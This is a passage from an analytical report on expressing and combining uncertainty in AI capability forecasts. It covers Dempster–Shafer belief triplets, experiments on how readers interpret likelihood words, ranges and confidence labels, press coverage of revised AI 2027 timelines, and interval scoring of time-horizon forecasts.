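
The Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Belief in a blank is 2/6, which add up to only 3/6. The other 3/6 is unassigned because three sides are hidden. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a 1/6 probability of a star would mean a 5/6 probability of a blank. The unassigned share shrinks as you see more of the die. If you turned it over and found one more star and two more blanks, the Belief, Plausibility and probability of a star would all be 2/6.

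### Two experts who both say 25%

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the event will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability:

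| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts can both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance. The other has almost no evidence, and the little there is favors no catastrophe by three to one. An official who hears only "25%" from each cannot tell how much either expert claims to know.

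Lohn uses this to reinterpret a real disagreement. In a study of AI extinction risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, a "concerned" group gave a probability of 25% and a group of skeptics gave 0.1%. The skeptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for extinction and would differ over the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn acknowledges that the arguments each group found convincing suggest that their Beliefs differed too. Researchers could have found out by asking, so he recommends that they ask forecasters not only for a probability but also how certain they are that the event will happen and how certain they are that it will not.

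Asking forecasters directly how much they don't know is much safer than inferring it from a probability. Some people who say "25%" may mean that they have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, or [0.25, 0, 0.75], where the last number is their ignorance. Lohn's formula would turn that into a probability of 100%.

### What conflict does when two experts are combined

Lohn's method treats an expert like a witness in court. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has an 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man.

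To combine two independent experts, multiply each part of one triplet by each part of the other and sort the products:

- for: C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂
- against: N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂
- ignorance: I₁I₂
- conflict: K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

The last line, K, covers the cases in which one expert is right that the event will happen and the other is right that it will not. They cannot both be right, so we need a rule for handling K. Dempster's rule discards K and divides the other three amounts by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule adds K to ignorance.

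In the paper's appendix, Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and interprets the rest of their views in three ways. In the third, an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Conflict | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0 | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
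| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.29 | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but 30% reliable | 0.026 | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

In the first row, the experts reinforce each other, so the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own. In the second, each provides strong evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined Belief falls well below both of theirs. Plausibility in that row is 4% under Dempster's rule but 32% under Yager's. Lohn thinks Yager's rule may suit cases where experts conflict because each has only part of the relevant information. In the third row, the experts conflict little, so the choice of rule hardly affects the result.

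The same two expert statements, "15% certain" and "20% certain", have led to Beliefs from 3% to 32%. Most of that range comes from how the analyst interpreted the statements, which is a good reason to ask experts for all three numbers.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, multiplying their views counts those articles twice. In that case Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part and rescales the results. For the two experts in the last row, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual views. Pooling seems the better default for forecasts of AI capabilities because so many of them start from METR's measurements.

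### A capability claim as a triplet

The reliability figures in the following example are invented. The claim is that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours, a month of work, on METR's software tasks.

The evidence for the claim is the trend. METR estimated a horizon of three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. The horizon needs 5.8 more doublings to reach the length in the claim, which it would do in autumn 2029 even at the slow pace of 212 days per doubling. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that the trend is a reliable guide for that long. If the trend is unreliable, it is not evidence either way, so the triplet is [0.6, 0, 0.4]. The evidence against the claim is an argument that shortages of electricity and chips will stop the growth first. The analyst gives this argument a reliability of 30%, so its triplet is [0, 0.3, 0.7].

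| | Shortage argument reliable (0.3) | Not reliable (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend reliable (0.6)** | conflict: 0.18 | for: 0.42 |
| **Not reliable (0.4)** | against: 0.12 | ignorance: 0.28 |

Dempster's rule divides by 0.82 and gives [0.51, 0.15, 0.34], so the Belief is 51% and the Plausibility 85%. Yager's rule gives 42% and 88%. A reader can see that about a third of the Dempster result is ignorance and that the case against the claim is weak. But if the 60% already allows for a shortage of chips, the analyst has counted the same doubt twice.

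### Where these tools come from

Belief and Plausibility belong to *Dempster–Shafer theory*. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed "upper and lower probabilities" in the 1960s for drawing conclusions from data. Glenn Shafer turned them into a general theory of evidence in a 1973 dissertation and a 1976 book, and AI researchers adopted the theory in 1981 for computer systems that had to reason under uncertainty, as Shafer recounts in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). Its simplest case dates to the 17th century, when Bishop George Hooper gave a rule for two independent witnesses who report the same event. That rule gives the 0.32 in the first row of Lohn's results (1 − 0.85 × 0.8).

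A related approach, *imprecise probability*, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. For the die, the set could include a distribution for every probability of a star from 1/6 to 4/6. Sets can express some knowledge that Belief cannot. For example, an expert might know only that none of three possible outcomes has more than a 50% chance. The computer scientist Judea Pearl shows in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that no assignment of Belief matches this knowledge.

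### Whether choices bring the single probability back

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, reply that people reveal a probability whenever they act. Their classic argument is about bets. Suppose one ticket pays $6 if the die shows a star and another pays $6 if it does not. Someone who prices them by Belief would value the first at $1 and the second at $2. If they sell both at those prices, they collect $3 and pay out $6 whatever the die shows. Only prices that follow the rules of probability avoid a certain loss.

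In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer asks why anyone should have to buy and sell at the same price. A cautious person could buy the star ticket for $1 or less and sell it for $4 or more, and buy the other ticket for $2 or less and sell it for $5 or more. Nobody can force a loss on this person. He adds that refusing to gamble at all is not incoherent either.

This answers the argument about bets, but a government or company often cannot refuse to choose. Suppose a company can spend $7 million now on preparations that will save it $10 million if the one-month claim comes true. The spending pays off on average if the probability is above 70%, but the range from 51% to 85% includes values on both sides of that threshold. Lohn's formula turns the triplet into 78%, so the company should spend. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 68%, so the company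 should not spend. A third method uses the ratio of the Plausibilities and gives 64%, which is also below 70%. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, applies this method to a medical case.

Lohn describes his formula as effectively giving ignorance a prior probability of 50%. But combining the triplet with a 50–50 prior by Dempster's rule gives the third figure, 64%. For the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Dempster's rule with the same prior gives almost 50%, while Lohn's formula gives 25%. His formula works for the die only if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which is a strong assumption when 99.6% of the die is hidden.

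Some defenders of the theory accept that it can't settle a choice alone. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, writes that when information is insufficient, no theory can prescribe an action without further assumptions. His method gives the same expected values as a probability analysis that makes the same assumption. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the many proposals since Shafer's book and finds that most blend expected utility with rules for decisions under complete ignorance. The Bayesians are therefore largely right about how the final decision gets made. But the company's choice shows only whether it acts as if the probability is above 70%, and the company would still want to know that a third of the case is ignorance before ruling out a delay.

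Pearl has a more specific objection to acting on Belief. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, his Belief rises to 50%, and it would rise just as much if he learned that it was turkey. Someone guided by Belief alone might therefore pay to learn which sandwich it is, even though the chance of winning stays at 50% either way.

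Shafer doubts that belief must always follow the principle behind this example, and notes that sets of distributions can violate it too. That is a weak defence of using Belief to choose actions, since Paul would be wasting his money. The objection is much weaker against Lohn's proposal, which keeps the question about probability and adds the others. Even Pearl thinks Belief offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

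### Zadeh's counterexample

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known criticism of Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is certainty of a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

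AI forecasts could easily produce the same result. If one expert puts 99% on full automation of coding before 2030 and 1% on the 2030s, and another puts 1% on the 2030s and 99% on later or never, Dempster's rule assigns 100% to the 2030s. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, but it also discards nearly everything the experts said.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. According to *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni showed in 2005 that the odd result came more from how Zadeh had modelled the situation than from the rule. Each doctor gives one disease a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise. The problem also arises outside Dempster–Shafer theory, since multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same certainty. It nearly disappears when the model allows for the doctors being wrong. If each doctor is 99% reliable and the remaining 1% is assigned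 to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 49% each and the tumour 1.5%.

Critics find this repair too convenient. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that two sources can conflict without being unreliable, and that Haenni discounted his sources by 20% without explaining the figure. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounts based on earlier information about a source, but not ones that analysts introduce after seeing a bad result. This suggests that analysts combining AI forecasts should discount every expert, since nobody's record justifies treating them as fully reliable about the 2030s, and should fix the discounts before comparing the answers. If the conflict is still large, they should publish it alongside the combined triplet.

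### Scoring a triplet afterwards

An analyst can compute a Brier score for a probability once the outcome is known, but a triplet has no equally natural score. If the analyst converts it to a probability with Lohn's formula and scores that, both of Lohn's 25% experts receive the same score, so neither has a reason to report ignorance honestly. If the analyst instead counts forecasters as right whenever they gave the outcome a high Plausibility, the safest report is always total ignorance, [0, 0, 1]. The analyst could add a penalty for ignorance, but would have to choose its size, and forecasters would adjust their reports to it.

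Lohn replies that triplets are mainly meant to help people think and communicate about risk, not to improve accuracy. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to show which method is more accurate. He also concedes that experts may give less accurate answers for Belief and Plausibility than for probability, because they have had more practice with probability. His reply is fair for human extinction but much less satisfactory for AI capabilities, where many claims come true or fail within a few years.

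Analysts could run a rougher test on a large collection of triplets. Of 100 claims with a Belief of 30% and a Plausibility of 70%, between about 30 and 70 should come true. This test treats the two numbers as limits on a probability, and Lohn warns that they do not always work that way when experts' judgments conflict. Shafer rejects that interpretation more firmly. He chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from probability bounds, so a forecaster who follows him cannot rely on this test.

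The reliabilities that go into a triplet may be easier to check than the claims they apply to. Lohn suggests that an expert's reliability, like a witness's, can be easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. In the one-month example, the 60% is an estimate of how often a trend like METR's stays on course for several years. Analysts could use past trends in other technologies to check whether it is too high, if they can agree on which ones resemble AI.

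## How readers understand ranges given in words, shading or numbers

Readers may misunderstand a forecast even when the forecaster has chosen carefully between scenarios, percentiles and defined words. Forecasters worry in particular that readers will make up their own numbers when a forecast gives none, or assume that a band drawn by judgement was computed from data. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to both errors, using forecasts about climate, weather, disease and security. None of the experiments below used a chart of AI capabilities, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

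### Likelihood words and the numbers readers give them

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 climate report. Participants estimated the probability that each sentence's authors had in mind. Some got no help, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and others saw a range of percentages printed beside each likelihood word.

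| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, no range beside the word | Median answer, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When no numerical range was printed, participants' median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Individual answers varied widely, and a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%, which the IPCC almost certainly did not intend.

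Printing the range beside the word reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. The median answer for "very unlikely" was still 17%, even though the sentence now included the figure of 10% or less. Some participants may have reported their own view of the risk rather than what they thought the authors meant.

The pattern holds well beyond one American university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than its authors intended. Printing numerical ranges with the terms reduced this misreading in every sample and made the terms' meanings more alike across languages.

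Intelligence reports have the same problem. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each likelihood word covered. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the word's official range. If a reader says 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

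The average overlap was 32% when participants saw only the words and 66% when the range followed each word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a small box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. One reason is that many people never look at the table or box. In an earlier online survey that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

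This is a problem for the usual practice of defining terms once, at the front of a report. Many readers of the NCSC's 2025 forecast probably saw "unlikely" without thinking of "25–35%", and the NCSC could easily have added the range after the word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no table defining its terms, so readers have to supply all the numbers themselves.

Organisations could instead change the definitions to suit their readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from how people use the words. People understood these better than the official scales of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. For the IPCC's terms, Budescu reports that about 40% of answers agreed with the new scale and 26% with the old one. But agreement rises partly because the outermost terms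 become less extreme. "Very unlikely" would cover a wider range of probabilities, making it even less useful for rare disasters.

Probability words are harder to interpret when the event is also vague. Participants in the 2009 study gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the first event was vague. Readers of a sentence such as "AI will likely transform research" have to interpret both "likely" and "transform", and they may disagree even more about "transform".

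Readers who misunderstand a word for uncertainty have no reason to object to it, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they understood it. The American intelligence officials who agreed on "serious possibility" in 1951 were content with the phrase until Sherman Kent asked them for percentages. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, defended the panel's existing terms by saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and nobody had seriously objected.

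### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many people who publish forecasts leave out the uncertainty because they fear it will hurt their credibility. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 90 people who make charts, including data scientists and journalists. The respondents were reluctant to show uncertainty because they thought it might weaken their message or overwhelm the audience.

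The evidence suggests that this fear is mostly misplaced if the forecaster gives numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third group saw no range and read only that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

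Across the four experiments, the numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The caveat also lowered trust in the people behind the figure by 0.21, but the range had no detectable effect on that trust. A single hedging word such as "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make readers think the figure was less certain.

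The researchers repeated the test on the live *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the first group did.

Unlike last quarter's unemployment, AI capabilities in 2030 cannot be known yet, even in principle. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of uncertainty by including a forecast. In May 2020 the researchers told some British participants how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week, and told others how many daily deaths modellers expected in the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths per day, and one group also saw its range of 371 to 1,081.

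That range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. A sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in the number, but not in its source. An organisation that writes "these projections are highly uncertain" and says nothing more has therefore probably chosen the worst option. In a larger study by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in a present-day COVID-19 statistic, but the vague caveat again lowered it more.

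The British study also shows that readers assume a forecast is uncertain even when no range is given. Among people who saw no range, those who read the forecast thought their number less certain than those who read the current figure thought theirs. Adding the range did not make the forecast seem more uncertain, although its upper end was 83% above the central estimate. Readers had apparently assumed a good deal of uncertainty already. Kerr and colleagues did not ask how much, so the range may still have corrected readers' idea of how uncertain the forecast was.

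Readers do not necessarily see a wider range as more uncertain. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers did not rate the figure as significantly more or less uncertain. But the original range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and few readers would know whether that is a lot. A range for AI in 2030 can easily span a factor of ten, and readers might well react to a range that wide.

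### Bands that look like boundaries

Even experts misread correctly computed intervals. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine misunderstood how error bars showing 95% confidence intervals relate to statistical significance. People without research training have to rely on how the picture looks.

The best-known example is the cone that American forecasters draw around a hurricane's predicted path to show where the storm's centre will probably go. The cone widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead. A viewer can easily mistake the widening for a growing storm, or assume that places outside the cone are safe when they may still be in danger.

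*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* compares summary displays with ensemble displays, which show many individual forecasts. It cites earlier research finding that novices misinterpret the common ways of drawing geospatial uncertainty, and concludes that the most noticeable part of a display can influence how people interpret it. In a storm forecast cone, that part is likely to be the edge. Drawing many possible paths removes the edge, but viewers may then focus on a single line that crosses their town.

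*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people used wind forecasts to decide whether to shut off a power line before strong winds could start a fire. They were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. Many seem to have followed a simple rule of acting if the interval crossed the danger line.

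That rule could mislead someone reading an AI chart. If METR's 2025 trend is extended to February 2030, the 95% interval for the doubling time gives a band of task lengths from 160 to 1,600 hours. A 50% interval from the same data would give roughly 270 to 570 hours, if the errors follow a bell curve. An official who worries about AI systems that can do 1,000-hour tasks would find that threshold inside the first band and outside the second, although the forecast is the same.

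The official could correct for this if the chart stated the percentage. An unweighted scenario band, such as the OECD's, has no percentage, and shading makes its assumed edges look like computed limits. Separate labelled lines without shading between them would be safer, because they look more like alternatives and less like a measurement with error bars.

### What a confidence label changes

A forecaster can also add the words "low confidence" to a chart that already shows a numerical range. Padilla and colleagues tested this in 2021 in two experiments with 90 people each. Participants imagined working for the Red Cross in Peru and deciding whether to send blankets for alpacas, which can die on freezing nights. Sending blankets cost $1,000 from a budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. Sending them therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of a freezing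 night was above one in six.

Each chart showed the forecast as a pile of dots. The first experiment used 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, so participants could count the dots at or below freezing. They made 12 decisions without a confidence label, then 36 with a label of high, medium or low confidence.

People took more risk than was best for their budget when the charts had no label, and were more cautious than was best when the label was "low confidence". The unlabelled charts always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The effect also varied a lot between participants. About half changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by no more than 1°F, while 17 of the 90 changed it by more than 2°F.

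In the second experiment the researchers also varied the spread of the dots. The spread affected people's decisions more than the label did. But when people rated their trust in the forecasts, they gave lower ratings to those labeled "low confidence" and paid hardly any attention to the spread.

In August 2026, Fygenson and colleagues published three preregistered experiments, with 923 people in total, that extend this work to line charts. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. Each chart showed wind speed over the past hour and a shaded 50% interval for the next hour. Participants had to turn the circuit off if they thought the risk of wind above 50 mph was too high.

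A correct choice earned 5 cents. Turning the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed 50 mph cost 10 cents. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the expected payoffs in cents are:

turning off: 5p − 2

leaving on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Turning the circuit off and leaving it on have equal expected earnings when p is 35%, so a participant who wanted to earn the most would turn it off above 35% and leave it on below. In the first experiment, 296 people saw charts with no label, a "low confidence" label or a "high confidence" label. The charts appeared in mixed order, so practice can't explain differences in how people responded to the three types.

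| Chance of dangerous wind | Payoff for turning off | Payoff for leaving on | Effect of "low confidence", compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.75 cents | 4.25 cents | no clear effect |
| 25% | −0.75 cents | 1.25 cents | odds of turning off rose by about 80% |
| 50% | 0.5 cents | −2.5 cents | odds fell by about a quarter |
| 75% | 1.75 cents | −6.25 cents | odds fell by about two-fifths |
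| 95% | 2.75 cents | −9.25 cents | no clear effect |

The label made people less sure of whatever the chart suggested, so more of them took precautions when the risk was fairly low and fewer did when it was high. The drop in precautions at high risk could easily have gone undetected in the alpaca study, because with a threshold of one in six, most of the difficult decisions concerned low probabilities.

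It is debatable whether this response is sensible. A person who distrusts a forecast might reasonably move its probability towards 50%. That could lift a 25% risk above the 35% threshold and justify turning the circuit off. But moving a 75% risk towards 50% cannot bring it below 35%, so this reasoning does not justify leaving the circuit on. Someone might still leave it on if they believed dangerous winds are rare in general. Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much a label should change a decision. In their task the outcomes matched the percentages in the charts, so on average both shifts cost participants money.

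For AI, the hesitation when risk is high is the more worrying result. If analysts put a 75% chance on some dangerous capability and add "low confidence", some officials may delay acting because of the label. That is another reason to state how far new evidence might move the estimate instead of writing only "low".

The "high confidence" label had almost no effect. It clearly changed decisions only at a 95% risk, where it made people more willing to turn the circuit off. Participants therefore treated a chart with no label much like one whose makers were highly confident. They did not have to tell a judged band from a computed one, but this is the closest evidence that readers make the second error. If people read AI charts the same way, they will assume a good confidence rating when a chart leaves it out.

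The participants in these studies were members of the public making decisions worth a few cents, using forecasts for the next hour or night. Experienced grid operators in a similar task tolerated much less risk, though chart design affected them in similar ways. An official planning for 2030 will have more time and advice but no repeated decisions to learn from. The direction of the effects seems more likely to carry over to such planning than their size.

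### Showing confidence in the chart itself

A caption can get lost when someone copies a chart into a presentation, so it would help if the drawing itself showed how good the evidence is. Fygenson and colleagues compared text against colour, blur and transparency in two experiments. Their second experiment used small icons below the chart, and their third applied colour, blur and transparency to the shaded interval.

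Colour, blurred icons and a more transparent interval all worked about as well as text in both places. But people strongly associated red, yellow and green with danger, so a red band could suggest a bad outcome when the forecaster meant weak evidence. This could be very confusing on a chart of AI capabilities, where a long time horizon may be good or bad news depending on the reader.

Blurring the edge of the band makes the interval look wider, so the reader sees a different range as well as lower confidence. To avoid this, the researchers kept the edge sharp and surrounded it with a grey fog that darkened as confidence fell. Participants found the fog a less intuitive sign of uncertainty than the blurred icons, and more suggestive of danger. Transparency seems the better choice for a band that forecasters want to mark as rough.

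The effects of the "medium" label were often hard to distinguish from those of "high". Two levels might serve readers nearly as well as three, although analysts who default to the middle level would have to choose between the other two.

The dots used in the alpaca study would suit a forecaster's percentiles. A 20-dot chart of Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full automation of coding would have two dots before mid-2027, eight between then and mid-2032, eight between mid-2032 and 2085, and two after 2085. A reader can see at once that the forecast allows for very early and very late dates. Padilla and colleagues report that such charts led to better decisions than interval plots in several earlier studies, though those studies concerned much nearer events.

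### How newspapers read AI 2027

Newspapers could have made both errors when they covered the revised *AI 2027* forecasts. In late 2025 and January 2026, several outlets reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for powerful AI. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what the articles got wrong.

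*AI 2027* mentioned its authors' uncertainty several times, and they had never claimed to be confident that a milestone such as artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. But *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that they had been. The year in the title had no probability beside it, and readers assumed one that was far too high.

The second mistake was subtler. Four newspapers compared numbers that measure different things, because a forecast of this kind can produce three different dates:

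- The *mode* is the single most likely year.
- The *median* is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened.
- The *median-parameter output* is the date a model gives when every input is set to its median.

The year 2027 was a mode, or most likely date, which comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In the simplified simulation with two guesses, each uncertain by a factor of two, the median wait for an Automated Coder was 21 months, but the most likely wait was about 12 months, with about a 23% chance that the system would arrive by then. A forecaster could truthfully give either number on the same day, and a journalist who saw the mode in April and the median in December would report a delay of nine months.

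The median-parameter output can also differ from the true median. Suppose a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a median wait of five years. A model with both inputs at their medians gives five years. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 50% × 50%, or 25%, so the true median must be later. If each wait is again lognormal, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 10 years, the milestone's median is about 6.7 years. If either breakthrough were enough by itself, the median would be about 3.7 years.

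*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the new model's median-parameter output and attributed that output to Daniel Kokotajlo, although the group's website used Lifland's inputs by default. *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

Comparing medians with medians gives a much smaller change. The AI Futures Project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, and the table follows the same convention.

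| Forecaster | Median for artificial general intelligence, April 2025 | Median, January 2026 | Change in median | Apparent change if measured from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years | about 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years | about 7.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the change was large enough to report. The group accepts some of the blame for the mismatched comparison, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A journalist comparing the earlier and later forecasts would have found the old mode and the new median.

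The authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs, and published the different kinds of date side by side. The last change is the most useful because it lets readers compare dates of the same kind. The new default only ensures that people who quote the website as Kokotajlo's view are quoting results based on his inputs. They could still mistake the date from a run with median inputs for a median date.

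The new paragraph in the foreword to *AI 2027* may not help much either, because people who know the work only from headlines will never see it. Even readers of the IPCC's reports rarely opened a table that was one click away. A commenter on the group's post suggested using standard likelihood words, which would probably help only if the percentages came with them. The safest place for a qualification is next to the year, in a sentence short enough for a newspaper to copy: "Kokotajlo now sees a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by December 2030; last April he said 2028."

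## How well judgement-based ranges have held up

The AI Futures Project now publishes its old and new medians side by side, so readers can see how far its forecasts have moved. But judging how good the forecasts were requires comparing them with what happened. For ranges, this means checking both how often the outcomes fell inside them and how wide they were.

### Scoring a range

Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, is the simpler measure. If a forecaster publishes 20 ranges at 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get 15 or fewer about 4% of the time, so 20 forecasts can reveal only a fairly large error. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is false for AI. Someone who underestimates a new training method will be too low on mathematics, programming and science in the same year,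 so 20 forecasts may hold little more information than two or three independent ones.

A forecaster can also reach 90% coverage by publishing 18 absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones. The *interval score*, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007) describe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prevents this by charging for width. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α:

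score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range, if it falls outside)

Lower scores are better. Take Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. Cotra's 60% range ran from 15 to 40 hours, so α is 0.4 and each hour outside the range costs 5 points. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. If that is still the record on 31 December, Cotra's range will beat both a narrower and a wider alternative:

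| 60% range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours (Cotra) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 to 20 hours | 5 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 40 |
| 5 to 100 hours | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The outcome so far is also close to Cotra's median of 24 hours. METR had moved to harder tasks by November, so this is not exactly the number Cotra was forecasting.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the range they believe. Raising the upper end by one hour adds 1 penalty point for width and removes 2/α points whenever the outcome is above the new upper end. This improves the expected score only if the chance of a higher outcome is above α/2, which is 20% for a 60% range. The best upper end for that range is therefore the forecaster's true 80th percentile, and the same reasoning puts the lower end at the 20th. For quantities that could differ by a factor of ten, scoring the logarithm is better, because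 otherwise a few very high outcomes will dominate the total.

The measured value used to check a forecast can also change. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old tasks, and in January 2026 it reported 214 minutes on its new ones. A forecast of 180 minutes would have been too high by the first estimate and too low by the second.

### The lower edge of the OECD band

The interval score can't be applied to an unweighted band because the band has no α. The same miss would add 4 points per hour to the score if the band were a 50% range and 40 points per hour if it were a 95% range. There is also no target rate to compare the band's coverage against, so we can only check whether something has happened that the band excludes.

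Only the lower edge of the OECD's four scenarios can fail this test, since the top scenario has no upper limit in 2030. The lower edge can fail before 2030 because AI developers rarely lose an ability once they have it. A horizon that is already above the lowest scenario will almost certainly still be above it in 2030.

In that scenario, horizons level off at double GPT-5's. Hobbs and colleagues list GPT-5's 50% horizon as 137 minutes, which puts the plateau at about 4.6 hours. (Their text also gives 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) The Government Office for Science reports a horizon of 12 hours, more than twice the plateau, by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper.

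Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks in January. On the new tasks, the plateau of double GPT-5's horizon is about 7.1 hours. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is still well above that, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and so included the plateau. The interval overstates the doubt about whether the model passed the plateau, because tasks that happened to be easy would have raised GPT-5's horizon too. Later measurements are clearly above the plateau. The November figure is 27 hours, and at an 80% success rate METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model in May was about three hours, against a plateau of 52 minutes.

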